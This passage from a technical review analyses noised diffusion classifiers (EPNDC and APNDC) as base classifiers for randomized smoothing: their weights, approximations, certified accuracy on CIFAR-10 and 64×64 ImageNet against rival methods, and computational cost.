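½ (1/σ²_t − 1/σ²_{t+1}) ‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − z‖².

This is the same penalty as for clean images, with z in place of x₀. EPNDC therefore still compares denoising errors, but with a different target.

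In the example, z = 1.33 x_τ − 0.33 x_{t+1}. It equals the clean image plus noise of level 0.58, so it is noisier than x_τ. But the noise in z is independent of the noise in the denoiser's input, x_{t+1}, so leaving noise in the output does not bring it closer to z on average. Averaged over all the noise, the squared distance from the output to z is the squared distance from the output to x₀ plus an amount that is the same for every label.

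EPNDC corrects both faults of the 2023 classifier. It gives the denoiser the right noise level, and on average it ranks the labels by how well the denoiser reconstructs the clean image given each label, without access to that image. But each vote uses only one noisy copy, so chance still affects the ranking.

### EPNDC's weights

The weights from the ELBO work poorly on noisy images, as they do on clean ones. Chen and colleagues compared several choices of weights at σ_τ = 0.25 on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

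| Weight on ‖A_t − B_t‖² | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Derived weight, zero for σ_t ≤ 1 | 82.8% |
| Normalized weight | 81.6% |
| "Linear" weight, zero for σ_t ≤ 0.5 | 77.0% |
| Derived weight | 67.5% |
| "Linear" weight | 43.8% |

The normalized weight divides each squared distance by its usual size, so that all noise levels contribute about equally. The divisor must be the same for every label, because otherwise each term would equal 1. With so few images, the normalized weight's result can't be distinguished from the best one, but the 15-point gain from dropping the low noise levels is too large to be chance.

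The form with z suggests that dropping the derived weights helps because they favour the levels at which the target, z, is noisiest. At σ_τ = 0.25, the noise in z has a level of 0.45 when σ_{t+1} = 0.3, but only 0.26 when σ_{t+1} = 1. Per unit of σ, a squared distance from z gets 37 times as much weight at σ_{t+1} = 0.3 as at σ_{t+1} = 1.

With a perfect denoiser, very small steps and unlimited sampling, the bound would equal log p(x_τ|y), and no other classifier would label more noisy images correctly on average. So the low accuracy of the derived weight must come from errors in the network, too few samples or both. Using a limited set of steps to approximate the noise levels may also reduce accuracy.

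For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues multiply w_t^(τ) by the ratio of the training weight to the ELBO weight for clean images. They chose this because training weights had worked best for clean images, but they saw no unique way to carry those weights over to noisy ones. Training weights normally replace the factor (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ³_{t+1}, which does not appear in their formula for noisy images. It does appear in the form with z when the steps are small, and replacing it there gives the same result as their multiplication, so the rule is more natural than they suggest.

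These weights still aren't optimal. Chen and colleagues report that dropping low noise levels helps here too, so the published results for EPNDC probably understate what the method could do. They also tried to learn the best weights from data, but the squared distances varied too much from sample to sample. Describing the weights by a smooth curve with fewer parameters was too slow, and they left finding the best weights as an open problem.

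### The approximate variant

APNDC replaces the noisy target with a denoised one. It runs the denoiser once on x_τ, without a label, to get

x̂ = h(x_τ, σ_τ),

and treats x̂ as if it were the clean image. The score to minimize is

e_y(x_τ) = Σ_{t>τ} w_t E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x̂‖².

This has the same form as the 2023 score, so the training weights can replace w_t directly. All labels are measured against the same x̂, and the sum includes only noise levels above σ_τ.

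Chen and colleagues justify the change by approximating the distribution of x_t given x_{t+1} and x_τ. They add the condition that x₀ = x̂ and then drop x_τ:

q(x_t | x_{t+1}, x_τ) = q(x_t | x_{t+1}, x_τ, x₀ = x̂) ≈ q(x_t | x_{t+1}, x₀ = x̂).

The equality is exact for any x₀. Noise accumulates step by step, so once we know x_τ, the clean image adds no information about x_t. The approximation comes from dropping x_τ, which replaces z with x̂ in the notation above.

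The approximation is poor if taken literally. In the example with σ_τ = 0.5, a typical z for a CIFAR-10 image lies about 32 units from x₀. Even if x̂ were exactly right, the means of the two distributions would be about 6 units, or about 16 standard deviations, apart, so a single sample would be enough to distinguish them.

Classification needs much less than this, because only the differences between labels matter. If x̂ = x₀, replacing z with x̂ leaves the average difference between any two labels unchanged and removes the noise in the target. If x̂ = x₀ + e, the difference between the scores of labels y and y′ at each noise level shifts, before weighting, by

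−2 e · (h_y − h_{y′}),

where h_y and h_{y′} are the denoiser's outputs under the two labels. An error e is therefore harmless unless it points along a direction in which the two reconstructions differ. A slightly wrong background would rarely matter, but an x̂ in which a cat's ears have disappeared might.

APNDC greatly reduces random variation but introduces some bias. The bias is worst when two classes are plausible, because x̂ may then be a blend of them. DensePure addresses this problem by sampling.

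### A nearly free ensemble

Chen and colleagues also describe APNDC as an ensemble of EPNDCs. Averaging EPNDC's scores over 100 fresh noisy copies of x̂ at level σ_τ would take about 100 times as many network evaluations as computing a single score.

The average has a simple formula, however. In each copy, the target z equals x̂ plus noise that is independent of the denoiser's input. Averaging over this noise turns ‖h − z‖² into ‖h − x̂‖² plus an amount that does not depend on the label. Dropping this amount gives APNDC's score, which needs only one network evaluation more than EPNDC's score because x̂ must also be computed.

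The paper reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, adapted from Kingma and Gao. The argument bounds the average log-likelihood of the fresh copies by comparing whole noising paths with whole generating paths. The comparison splits into one term per step, and each term is a denoising error measured against x̂.

The formula can fairly be called an ensemble, but its members are less independent than the word may suggest because they all start from the same x̂. If the denoiser has turned the cat into something like a dog, the mistake affects every member. Averaging reduces the effect of random noise but does not correct this error.

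In the experiments, APNDC's certified accuracy was 3 points higher than EPNDC's at a radius of 0.25 and 15 points higher at 0.75, with the same number of noise levels. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to EPNDC's weights and to the ensemble effect. With a perfect network and unlimited sampling, EPNDC would be at least as accurate as APNDC on noisy images, so the gap also measures how far the real classifier is from those conditions.

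### How this differs from denoising first

APNDC resembles the simpler method of denoising x_τ and running the 2023 classifier on the result. Both compare the denoiser's outputs with a cleaned image, but the simpler method also uses the noise levels below σ_τ, which usually have large weights.

Noise levels below σ_τ test details that the noisy copy no longer determines. At σ_τ = 0.5, fine texture in x̂ is mostly the denoiser's guess or missing. If the classifier adds noise of level 0.05 and picks the label that best explains the texture, its choice depends largely on flaws in x̂. The ELBO for x_τ excludes these levels because the paths that generate x_τ stop at step τ.

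The paper is inconsistent about a second difference between the methods. Chen and colleagues say in one remark that APNDC adds noise to x_τ to make its noisier images x_t, whereas the simpler method adds noise to the denoised image x̂. But in their derivation they sample x_t around x̂, and in their appendix they describe APNDC as denoising the input and then adding noise back. If the appendix is right, the methods differ mainly in their range of noise levels.

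| Method | Noise added to | Output compared with | Noise levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 classifier on a clean image | x₀ | x₀ | all |
| Denoise, then 2023 classifier | denoised image | denoised image | all |
| EPNDC | x_τ | z, in the simplified form | above σ_τ |
| APNDC | x_τ (remark) or x̂ (appendix) | x̂ | above σ_τ |

Both versions of APNDC are reasonable, since adding noise to x_τ preserves information that x̂ may have lost, while adding it to x̂ makes the ensemble argument exact. Whichever version the experiments used, it beat denoising first by about 12 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. The final method departs from the theory, but the theory was useful for identifying which noise levels to leave out.

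### Why the approximations cannot invalidate the certificate

The classifier only approximates p(y|x_τ), but the approximations cannot make a certified radius wrong. It uses the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood, training weights in place of ELBO weights, x̂ in place of z, and a limited number of noise samples in place of the full average.

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiably robust networks, notes that the limit of 1/σ_τ on how fast Φ⁻¹(pA) can change depends only on the noise level. The proof does not depend on the quality of the diffusion model.

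The smoothing theorem still applies even though an NDC draws noise of its own and may give different answers on the same x_τ. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) states the theorem for any "deterministic or random function". Let F(x_τ) be the probability that the classifier answers "cat" on x_τ. F is a deterministic function with values between 0 and 1, and the share of votes for "cat" is its average over the smoothing noise. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the usual radius, σ_τ Φ⁻¹(pA), for any such function.

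An extreme example is a base classifier that ignores the image and always answers "cat". With 10,000 votes at σ_τ = 0.25, it gets a certified radius of 0.80 for every image. Every certificate is valid because no perturbation changes the answer, but the answer is correct for only one in ten CIFAR-10 images.

A poor approximation therefore reduces both accuracy and certified radius. Suppose a good NDC gives the correct class 95% of the votes on an image at σ_τ = 0.5, and a cruder one gives it 85%. Ignoring sampling error, the radius falls from 0.82 to 0.52. If the correct class's share fell below one half, the procedure would abstain or, if another class had a majority, certify the wrong label.

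This is a large practical advantage over Theorem 3.1, where the weights and noise levels entered the Lipschitz constant, so changing them changed the proof. Here, one can choose them freely, even on the test images, without affecting the validity of the radius for any given image. Choosing them on the test images could still make the reported accuracy too optimistic, and the comparison of EPNDC's weights did use the same 512 images as the certification experiments.

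The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that votes are independent, so each vote needs fresh smoothing noise and, if the base classifier is random, fresh internal noise. Labels within a vote can share the same internal noise, since this is part of how the base classifier works. One could also fix the internal noise once for all votes, but the certificate would then apply only to the classifier with that particular noise.

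### Smoothing a classifier that is already smooth

Chen and colleagues say that the base classifier's own smoothness might help tighten the certificate, but they did not use it in their experiments.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, prove the bound that follows from Stein's lemma, and do so for any noise level σ. If a base classifier's probability for a class has Lipschitz constant L, the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most

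L erf(1 / (2√2 Lσ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. The benefit is greatest when L = 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ, which is when the classifier's own smoothness and the smoothing noise would give equally good limits. Combining them then lowers the limit by 21% and increases the linear radius by about 26%.

To test this, Delattre and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 5. At a radius of 0.25, its certified accuracy was 27.2% using the Lipschitz constant alone, 28.2% using smoothing alone and 39.1% using both. All three figures use linear radii, so they do not show that the combination improves on the usual non-linear certificate by as much.

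The formula applies to averaged probabilities, not votes. Average probabilities can also be easier to estimate. If a classifier's probability for "cat" varies only slightly around one half from copy to copy, its votes still switch between 0 and 1, so their average takes many more samples to estimate. But using probabilities instead of votes reduces the top class's lead.

Delattre and colleagues therefore choose between hard votes and several softer alternatives for each image, then certify with a fresh set of noisy copies. This raised the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' denoise-then-classify method on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 60.2% at a radius of 0.5. The procedure does not require the value of L, so the gain does not come from the new formula.

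*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) later gave a non-linear version. It bounds how fast Φ⁻¹(p) can change for a base classifier with a known Lipschitz constant by solving an equation numerically for each value of p. The improvement is largest when the classifier is unsure. For p close to 1, the new radius is nearly the same as the old one, so the images with the largest certified radii gain least.

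A valid L is hard to find. For an ordinary ResNet-110 network trained with noise of level 0.5, Delattre and colleagues searched near the test images and found a Lipschitz constant of about 19. Multiplying the layers' constants gave an upper bound of about 10 billion. Only the upper bound is safe to use in a proof, but it is too large to be useful here. They therefore present their improved accuracies as approximations that help explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee.

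Theorem 3.1 gives the 2023 diffusion classifier a small proven constant, which seems to avoid this problem, but the proof does not carry over to APNDC. It relies on every network output being averaged over Gaussian noise, whereas x̂ comes from a single run on x_τ. A small change in x_τ could in principle change x̂ a great deal, and nobody has a useful limit on how much.

Even with such a limit, the probabilities would need rescaling. With averaged errors and ten classes, the top class can lead by at most 23% to 8.5%, which gives a non-linear radius of only 0.32σ_τ, far below what hard votes can achieve. Multiplying the scores by a constant would widen the lead, but it would also make the probabilities less smooth and closer to hard votes.

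Other kinds of extra information do not require a smooth base classifier. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* derives a certificate from pA and the length of its gradient, which measures how steeply the vote share changes at the image. This would work with an NDC's hard votes, although one would also have to estimate the gradient from noisy copies. Chen and colleagues used the standard radius, R = σ_τ Φ⁻¹(pA), for all their certified results.

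## 2024 to 2026: certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Chen and colleagues used noised diffusion classifiers as base classifiers and certified much larger radii than Theorem 3.1 had allowed. On CIFAR-10, their best version correctly classifies 82.2% of test images with a certified radius of at least 0.25, and 70.7% with a radius of at least 0.5, more than any earlier method in their comparison. It no longer leads at a radius of 1.0, where a denoise-then-classify method did clearly better in 2025.

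### The tests

Chen and colleagues followed the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, simplified by setting pB = 1 − pA. They certified 512 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On CIFAR-10 they used the EDM diffusion model, which has 55 million parameters, without further training or extra data.

For each vote, the classifier scores every label at 100 or 1,000 evenly spaced noise levels. Because this is slow, Chen and colleagues took only 10,000 votes per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, a tenth as many as the rival methods used.

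### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers with four denoise-then-classify methods and several methods that train a classifier for smoothing. The table below includes the two strongest denoise-then-classify methods, DensePure and the single denoising pass of Carlini and colleagues, and three of the trained methods. "Noise training" is the original approach of Cohen and colleagues. SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, adds adversarial training, and Boosting, by Horváth and colleagues, combines several networks. All figures are percentages. Clean accuracy depends on σ, so the second column gives it for the σ values used at radii 0.25 and 1.0.

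| Method | Clean | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 91.2 / 77.3 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 89.5 / 76.2 | 80.7 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | 89.1 / 74.8 | 77.4 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| Denoise, then the 2023 diffusion classifier | 87.5 / 73.4 | 68.8 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
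| DensePure | 87.6 / 73.6 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Single denoising pass, then a classifier | 88.0 / 74.2 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| Boosting | 83.4 / 73.0 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 82.0 / 64.0 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 32.0 |
| Noise training | 75.0 / 65.0 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

APNDC's first three certified accuracies come from one classifier, at σ = 0.25, which has 91.2% clean accuracy. Boosting's come from three different settings, and the one that reaches 52.4% at radius 0.75 has only 71.6% clean accuracy. This matters because a user has to choose σ without knowing how large an attack will be.

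From the table, we can also work out that the average radius for APNDC at σ = 0.25 is between 0.52 and about 0.64. The lower figure counts each correctly labelled image at the largest radius in the table that it reaches, and every other image as zero. The best average from Theorem 3.1 was 0.156.

Denoising first and then using a diffusion classifier does worse at every radius than a single denoising pass with an ordinary classifier, by 5 points at 0.25 and at 1.0. Replacing the separate classifier with a diffusion classifier therefore does not automatically improve accuracy on denoised images. APNDC's advantage comes from adapting the classifier to noisy inputs.

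### Why larger radii are harder

A large radius requires nearly unanimous votes. The table below gives the share of votes the correct class needs, calculated from the Clopper–Pearson bound with α = 0.001.

| Radius and noise level | 1,000 votes | 10,000 votes | 100,000 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R = 0.25 at σ = 0.25 | 87.7% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| R = 0.5 at σ = 0.25, or R = 1.0 at σ = 0.5 | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
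| R = 0.75 at σ = 0.25 | impossible | 99.97% | 99.90% |

At σ = 0.25 with 10,000 noisy copies of an image, a classifier can certify a radius of 0.75 only if it misclassifies at most three of the copies. APNDC does this for 54.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so noise rarely changes its predictions on those images.

EPNDC is much less consistent. It slightly beats DensePure at radius 0.25 but is 15 points behind at 0.75. If 1% of the votes on an image are for the wrong class, the certified radius is about 0.55, so the image counts toward certified accuracy at 0.5 but not at 0.75. EPNDC's noisy target probably causes many such votes. Chen and colleagues describe EPNDC as the best method that uses no extra data, but their table supports this only at 0.25. Boosting does slightly better at 0.5 and much better at larger radii.

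Reducing the number of noise levels has a similar effect. Going from 1,000 to 100 lowers APNDC's certified accuracy by less than 2 points at radii 0.25 and 0.5, and by 3 to 4 points at 0.75 and 1.0. A less precise estimate of each score rarely changes the majority vote, but it changes enough individual votes to prevent the near-unanimous results that larger radii require.

### How large is the lead?

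Chen and colleagues report that APNDC beats the previous best method, DensePure, by 5.6, 6.1 and 4.1 points at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On 512 images, a certified accuracy of 82.2% has a standard error of 1.7 points and a margin of error of ±3.3 points, which rises to about ±4 points at the larger radii. Four more failures would have made the claim of "over 70%" at radius 0.5 false.

DensePure's results are uncertain too. They are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be in a test on 500 images. If the two sets of images are unrelated, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points at radius 0.25 and 6 points at 0.5 and 0.75. The gains at 0.25 and 0.5 are then just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the gain at 0.75 is too small for that. If the sets overlap, the comparison is more precise, but we cannot calculate by how much from the published figures.

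DensePure is also the wrong comparison at radius 0.75, where Boosting is the best earlier method in the table, at 52.4%. APNDC leads Boosting by 2.1 points, about half the gain that Chen and colleagues report. At radius 1.0, Boosting leads APNDC by 0.6 points. Both differences are too small to mean much with 512 images.

#### Fewer votes

APNDC had a tenth as many votes as its rivals, which lowers its certified radii. Chen and colleagues expect this to hurt most at large σ, but by the calculation above, it hurts most when the radius is close to the largest certifiable one. At R = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, ten times as many votes would allow about 100 votes in 100,000 to go to other classes, instead of 3 in 10,000. At R = 1.0 and σ = 0.5, the share of votes that must agree would fall only from 98.2% to 97.9%.

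Sun and colleagues later ran the off-the-shelf method of Carlini and colleagues with 10,000 votes per image. At σ = 0.25, it certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 and 35.3% at radius 0.75. With 100,000 votes, the figures in Chen and colleagues' table are 56.2% and 41.6%. Using fewer votes made no visible difference at 0.5 but seems to have lowered accuracy by about 6 points at 0.75. With more votes, APNDC might gain several points at 0.75, which would give it a clearer lead over Boosting, but its position at 1.0 would probably not change much.

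#### Extra data

DensePure and the single denoising pass both used a classifier trained on additional photographs from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection than CIFAR-10, while APNDC used no additional photographs. When Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the single denoising pass with ResNet-110, a much smaller classifier, they certified 61.4% of images at radius 0.25 and 45.2% at 0.5, compared with 73.8% and 56.2% for the version in Chen and colleagues' table. The two classifiers differ in size as well as training data, so we can't attribute the whole difference of 11 or 12 points to the extra photographs. Still, a good part of the accuracy of DensePure and the single denoising pass comes from a strong separate classifier, which APNDC does not use.

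#### The choice of rival

Other choices made the competing methods look weaker. To check whether their diffusion model gave them an advantage, Chen and colleagues ran single-pass denoising with the EDM model their own method uses and a Wide ResNet classifier. It certified 76.6%, 59.8% and 41.0% of images at the three smaller radii. The first two figures are about 3 and 4 points higher than those in the table, though Chen and colleagues call the results nearly identical and conclude that the choice of diffusion model matters little. They also changed the classifier, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the diffusion model. With these results as the baseline, APNDC's lead over single-pass denoising at radius 0.25 falls from 8.4 points to 5.6.

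The table also omits a stronger version of the denoise-then-classify method, which retrains the classifier on denoised images. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-110, retraining raised certified accuracy by 8 points at radius 0.25 and by 20 points at radius 1.0. The gains might be smaller for a stronger classifier, but retraining would probably bring the method closer to APNDC. Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in what an off-the-shelf model can do, which is a reason to leave this version out, but several methods in their table also require special training.

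The SmoothAdv baseline in Chen and colleagues' table is also low. Hedayatnia and colleagues quote certified accuracies for it of 74.9%, 63.4%, 51.9% and 39.6% at radii of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, which are 7 to 11 points higher. The two groups probably took their numbers from different versions of the method. Against the higher figures, APNDC still leads by 7.3 points at 0.25 and 0.5, but by only 2.6 points at 0.75, and it is slightly behind at 1.0.

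The lead at small radii therefore looks real, though it may be smaller than the published one if the rivals are run at their best. At larger radii, the certificate requires near-unanimous votes, and the trained methods have an advantage because the diffusion model was not trained to vote consistently. One of these methods, Consistency, rewards a network during training for giving the same answer on different noisy copies of an image. Its clean accuracy at the σ used for radius 1.0 is only 52.3%, but it certifies 37.8% of images at that radius, almost three quarters of those it labels correctly. APNDC labels 77.3% correctly and certifies about half of them.

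### ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels

Fully scoring all thousand ImageNet classes for every vote would be impractical, so Chen and colleagues used a version of APNDC that quickly discards unlikely classes. They also reduced the images to 64 × 64 pixels because, they say, no class-conditional diffusion model existed for 256 × 256 images.

| Method | Clean | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
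| APNDC | 54.4 / 43.5 | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
| Single denoising pass, then a classifier | 41.1 / 39.4 | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| DensePure | 37.7 / 37.7 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| Consistency | 43.6 / 31.4 | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 44.4 / 34.7 | 37.4 | 27.9 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Noise training | 45.5 / 37.0 | 37.3 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 15.1 |

On ImageNet, APNDC leads the best rival by 7 to 11 points at every radius, more than the margin of error of at most about 6 points. Its largest lead is at radius 1.0, where it had no lead on CIFAR-10. APNDC was again at a disadvantage because it used fewer votes. To certify an image at radius 0.5, it could lose only 9 of its 1,000 votes, while a rival with 10,000 votes could lose about 180.

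The baselines are the weak point of the comparison. None of the rival methods had published code for images of this size, so Chen and colleagues ran them all themselves. For the trained methods, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with the default settings for ordinary ImageNet, which may not be ideal for much smaller images. For the denoise-then-classify methods, they shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels, enlarged it to 256 × 256, and gave the result to a classifier. Enlarging does not restore the lost detail, so the classifier had to label blurred photographs. They also used small classifiers without extra training data, although these methods normally benefit from large classifiers.

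The comparison is fair in that every method started from the same 64 × 64 pixels, but the rivals' ImageNet results were not tuned by their own developers, as their CIFAR-10 results were. DensePure beat the single denoising pass at all four radii on CIFAR-10 but at only one of four on ImageNet, which may be chance or may mean that the set-up did not suit it. Boosting, the strongest rival at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, is missing from the ImageNet results. We therefore can't tell whether APNDC's lead is larger on ImageNet because it works well with many classes or because its competitors were weaker.

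### Comparing image sizes

Certified accuracies at full resolution are much higher. With a large classifier, Sun and colleagues certified 64.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 using the off-the-shelf single denoising pass. The same method certified 30.7% in Chen and colleagues' test on small images. The 64.4% is not directly comparable with APNDC's 38.3%, because the small images contain less information and the classifiers were different.

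Radii at different resolutions are not directly comparable either. Suppose a classifier first shrinks a 256 × 256 image to 64 × 64 by averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels. This reduces the length of any perturbation by a factor of at least 4. The factor is exactly 4 if the attacker changes all the pixels within each block equally, and more otherwise. If the classifier certifies a radius R on the small image, it is therefore certifiably robust within 4R on the large one.

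By this calculation, which does not come from the paper, APNDC's results correspond to certified accuracies of 46.3% at radius 1.0, 38.3% at 2.0, 35.2% at 3.0 and 32.8% at 4.0 for full-size images. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64% at radius 1.0, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0 with full-size images and a large classifier.

| Full-size radius | APNDC, converted from 64 × 64 pixels | Hedayatnia and colleagues' method |
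| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 46.3% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 38.3% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 35.2% | 29% |

The conversion assumes that the small images come from block averaging, and Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their figures have margins of error of about 9 or 10 points. The results do not establish which method is better, but they suggest that the low resolution hurts APNDC at small radii and may help it at large ones, since averaging removes much of the noise that smoothing requires.

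### Later methods

Hedayatnia and colleagues published the most direct challenge to APNDC's results in 2025. They use the single denoising pass but retrain the classifier. For each training image, they start with random noise, change it slightly to increase the classifier's error after denoising, and train on the denoised result. The classifier learns to handle the denoiser's worst mistakes as well as its typical ones.

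The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used 10,000 votes per image, as Chen and colleagues did, and tested 500 images. The table compares three versions of the paper's denoise-then-classify pipeline, all with ResNet-110, to APNDC with 1,000 noise levels.

| Method | Clean | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APNDC | 91.2 / 77.3 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
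| Off-the-shelf classifier | 78.4 / 62.0 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Retrained on ordinary denoised images | 79.0 / 72.8 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Retrained on difficult denoised images | 75.2 / 75.2 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

APNDC leads by about 13 points at radius 0.25 and 8 at 0.5. The two methods are level at 0.75, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' method leads by 8.4 points at 1.0, more than the margin of error of about 6. Their classifier's clean accuracy is close to APNDC's at the σ used for radius 1.0, and both methods used the same number of votes. The difference is therefore mainly in consistency, where their training gives the classifier an obvious advantage.

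Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results at radii 0.75 and 1.0 as the best so far, but their comparison omits APNDC, which had already reached practically the same accuracy at 0.75. The omission does not affect their claim at 1.0. It matters more at the smaller radii, where they name SmoothAdv as the leading method although APNDC's published figures are 7 points higher.

Their training might also work with a stronger classifier than ResNet-110, which could narrow the gap at small radii. One could instead try to train a diffusion model to give more consistent votes, but that would make APNDC less simple, since its results come from an existing model built to generate images.

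Unlike Chen and colleagues, Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested their method on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it certified 92.0% of images at radius 1.25. Methods without a denoiser did better at the smallest radii, certifying up to 99.0% at radius 0.25, compared with 95.4% for Hedayatnia and colleagues' best version.

### One classifier for all radii

All these tables report each method's accuracy at each radius with the best σ for that radius, but a real smoothed classifier has only one σ and cannot achieve all the accuracies in its row. The dual smoothing scheme of Sun and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing σ for each image.

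The scheme has two stages. A smoothed network first chooses σ for the image by vote, and a smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ. The certificate holds as long as neither answer changes, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two stages' radii. Each stage is allowed a failure rate of 0.05%, which keeps the total within the usual 0.1%.

After retraining the classifier for this scheme, Sun and colleagues certified 57.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 45.3% at 0.5, 34.2% at 0.75, 17.8% at 1.25 and 3.1% at 2.5. At most radii, these results are better than those of Multiscale, an earlier scheme that also adapts σ to the image. For example, Multiscale certified 39.2% at 0.5.

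APNDC at σ = 0.25 is 20 to 25 points ahead of the dual scheme at each of the three smaller radii, but cannot certify the larger ones. Most of this gap comes from the base classifier and from the compromises needed to cover a wide range of radii. Even the off-the-shelf single denoising pass, run at a fixed σ of 0.25, certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, 12 points more than the dual scheme, though it certified 0% at radius 1.0.

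The dual scheme's certificate allows a different base classifier for each σ. Sun and colleagues tested this with separate specialists for small and large radii, and stronger specialists gave better results. APNDC could be the specialist for σ = 0.25, with a classifier like Hedayatnia and colleagues' for larger σ. The system's accuracy would depend on how reliably the first stage sent each image to the right specialist. It would also be slow, because APNDC with 1,000 noise levels needs about 10,000 network evaluations for a single vote.

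## 2023 to 2026: the cost of one prediction and of one certificate

A diffusion classifier is slow because labeling one image takes K × T network evaluations, one for each of K classes at each of T noise levels. In randomized smoothing this yields a single vote, so a certificate from N votes takes K × T × N evaluations. APNDC also runs the denoiser once per vote to estimate the clean image, and the procedure uses 100 extra votes to find the most common class. Together these add at most about 10%.

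### Counting evaluations

For CIFAR-10, with 100 noise levels and 10,000 votes, the total is 10 × 100 × 10,000 = 10⁷ evaluations per image. Chen and colleagues report 10⁸ for this setting and 10⁹ for the version with 1,000 noise levels, both ten times what their own formula gives. They report 4 × 10⁸ for DensePure. DensePure uses 400 evaluations per vote, so 100,000 votes should take 4 × 10⁷, assuming its CIFAR-10 settings match those in their ImageNet calculation. All three figures therefore seem to be too high by a factor of ten, so the ratios between them would be unaffected.

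In the published experiments, APNDC with 100 noise levels needs a quarter of DensePure's evaluations, but only because it uses a tenth as many votes. Each of its votes takes 1,000 evaluations, compared with DensePure's 400. The version with 1,000 noise levels, which has the best certified accuracy, takes 10,000 evaluations per vote and 2.5 times as many as DensePure in total. Both methods need far more evaluations than the single denoising pass of Carlini and colleagues, which takes one evaluation and one run of an ordinary classifier per vote. With 100,000 votes, it needs 100,000 evaluations, a hundredth of APNDC's total with 100 noise levels and a thousandth of its total with 1,000.

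The problem is much worse on ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes. Even with only 1,000 votes, scoring every class at 100 noise levels takes 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 10⁸ evaluations per image. Chen and colleagues give approximate running times for 64 × 64 pixel images on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The last two columns are conversions of these times.

| Method | Votes | Seconds per image | Days per image | GPU-years for 512 images |
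| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APNDC, scoring all classes | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁶ | 35 | 49 |
| DensePure | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| APNDC, discarding unlikely classes | 1,000 | 10⁵ | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The last column gives the time for a single noise level σ, and certifying the test images at all three levels would take three times as long. Here too, APNDC takes less total time than DensePure because it uses fewer votes. Each vote takes about 100 seconds with APNDC and about 30 with DensePure. Comparing total times is still reasonable, since APNDC achieved higher certified accuracy on these images with fewer votes. But DensePure could also have saved time by using fewer votes, probably without losing much accuracy at small radii.

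### A prediction, a smoothed prediction and a certificate

A single prediction on the original image, without smoothing, requires the least computation. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests with 1,000 noise levels, the plain diffusion classifier took 9.76 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 3090, or about a millisecond per evaluation. An ordinary network took 0.01 seconds per image.

DiffPure took 0.60 seconds for 101 evaluations, or about six milliseconds each. Its steps have to run one after another, but a diffusion classifier's evaluations are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once and the work can be divided among as many cards as are available.

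A smoothed prediction is the majority vote over perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input. It gives a label but no radius; a certificate requires thousands of votes. The table lists the estimated time for each on one RTX 3090, based on an assumed one millisecond per evaluation for CIFAR-10 and 100 seconds per vote for ImageNet.

| Use | CIFAR-10, 100 noise levels | CIFAR-10, 1,000 noise levels | ImageNet, discarding unlikely classes |
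| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prediction | 1 second | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Smoothed prediction, 100 votes | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Certificate, 10,000 votes (1,000 on ImageNet) | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 28 hours |

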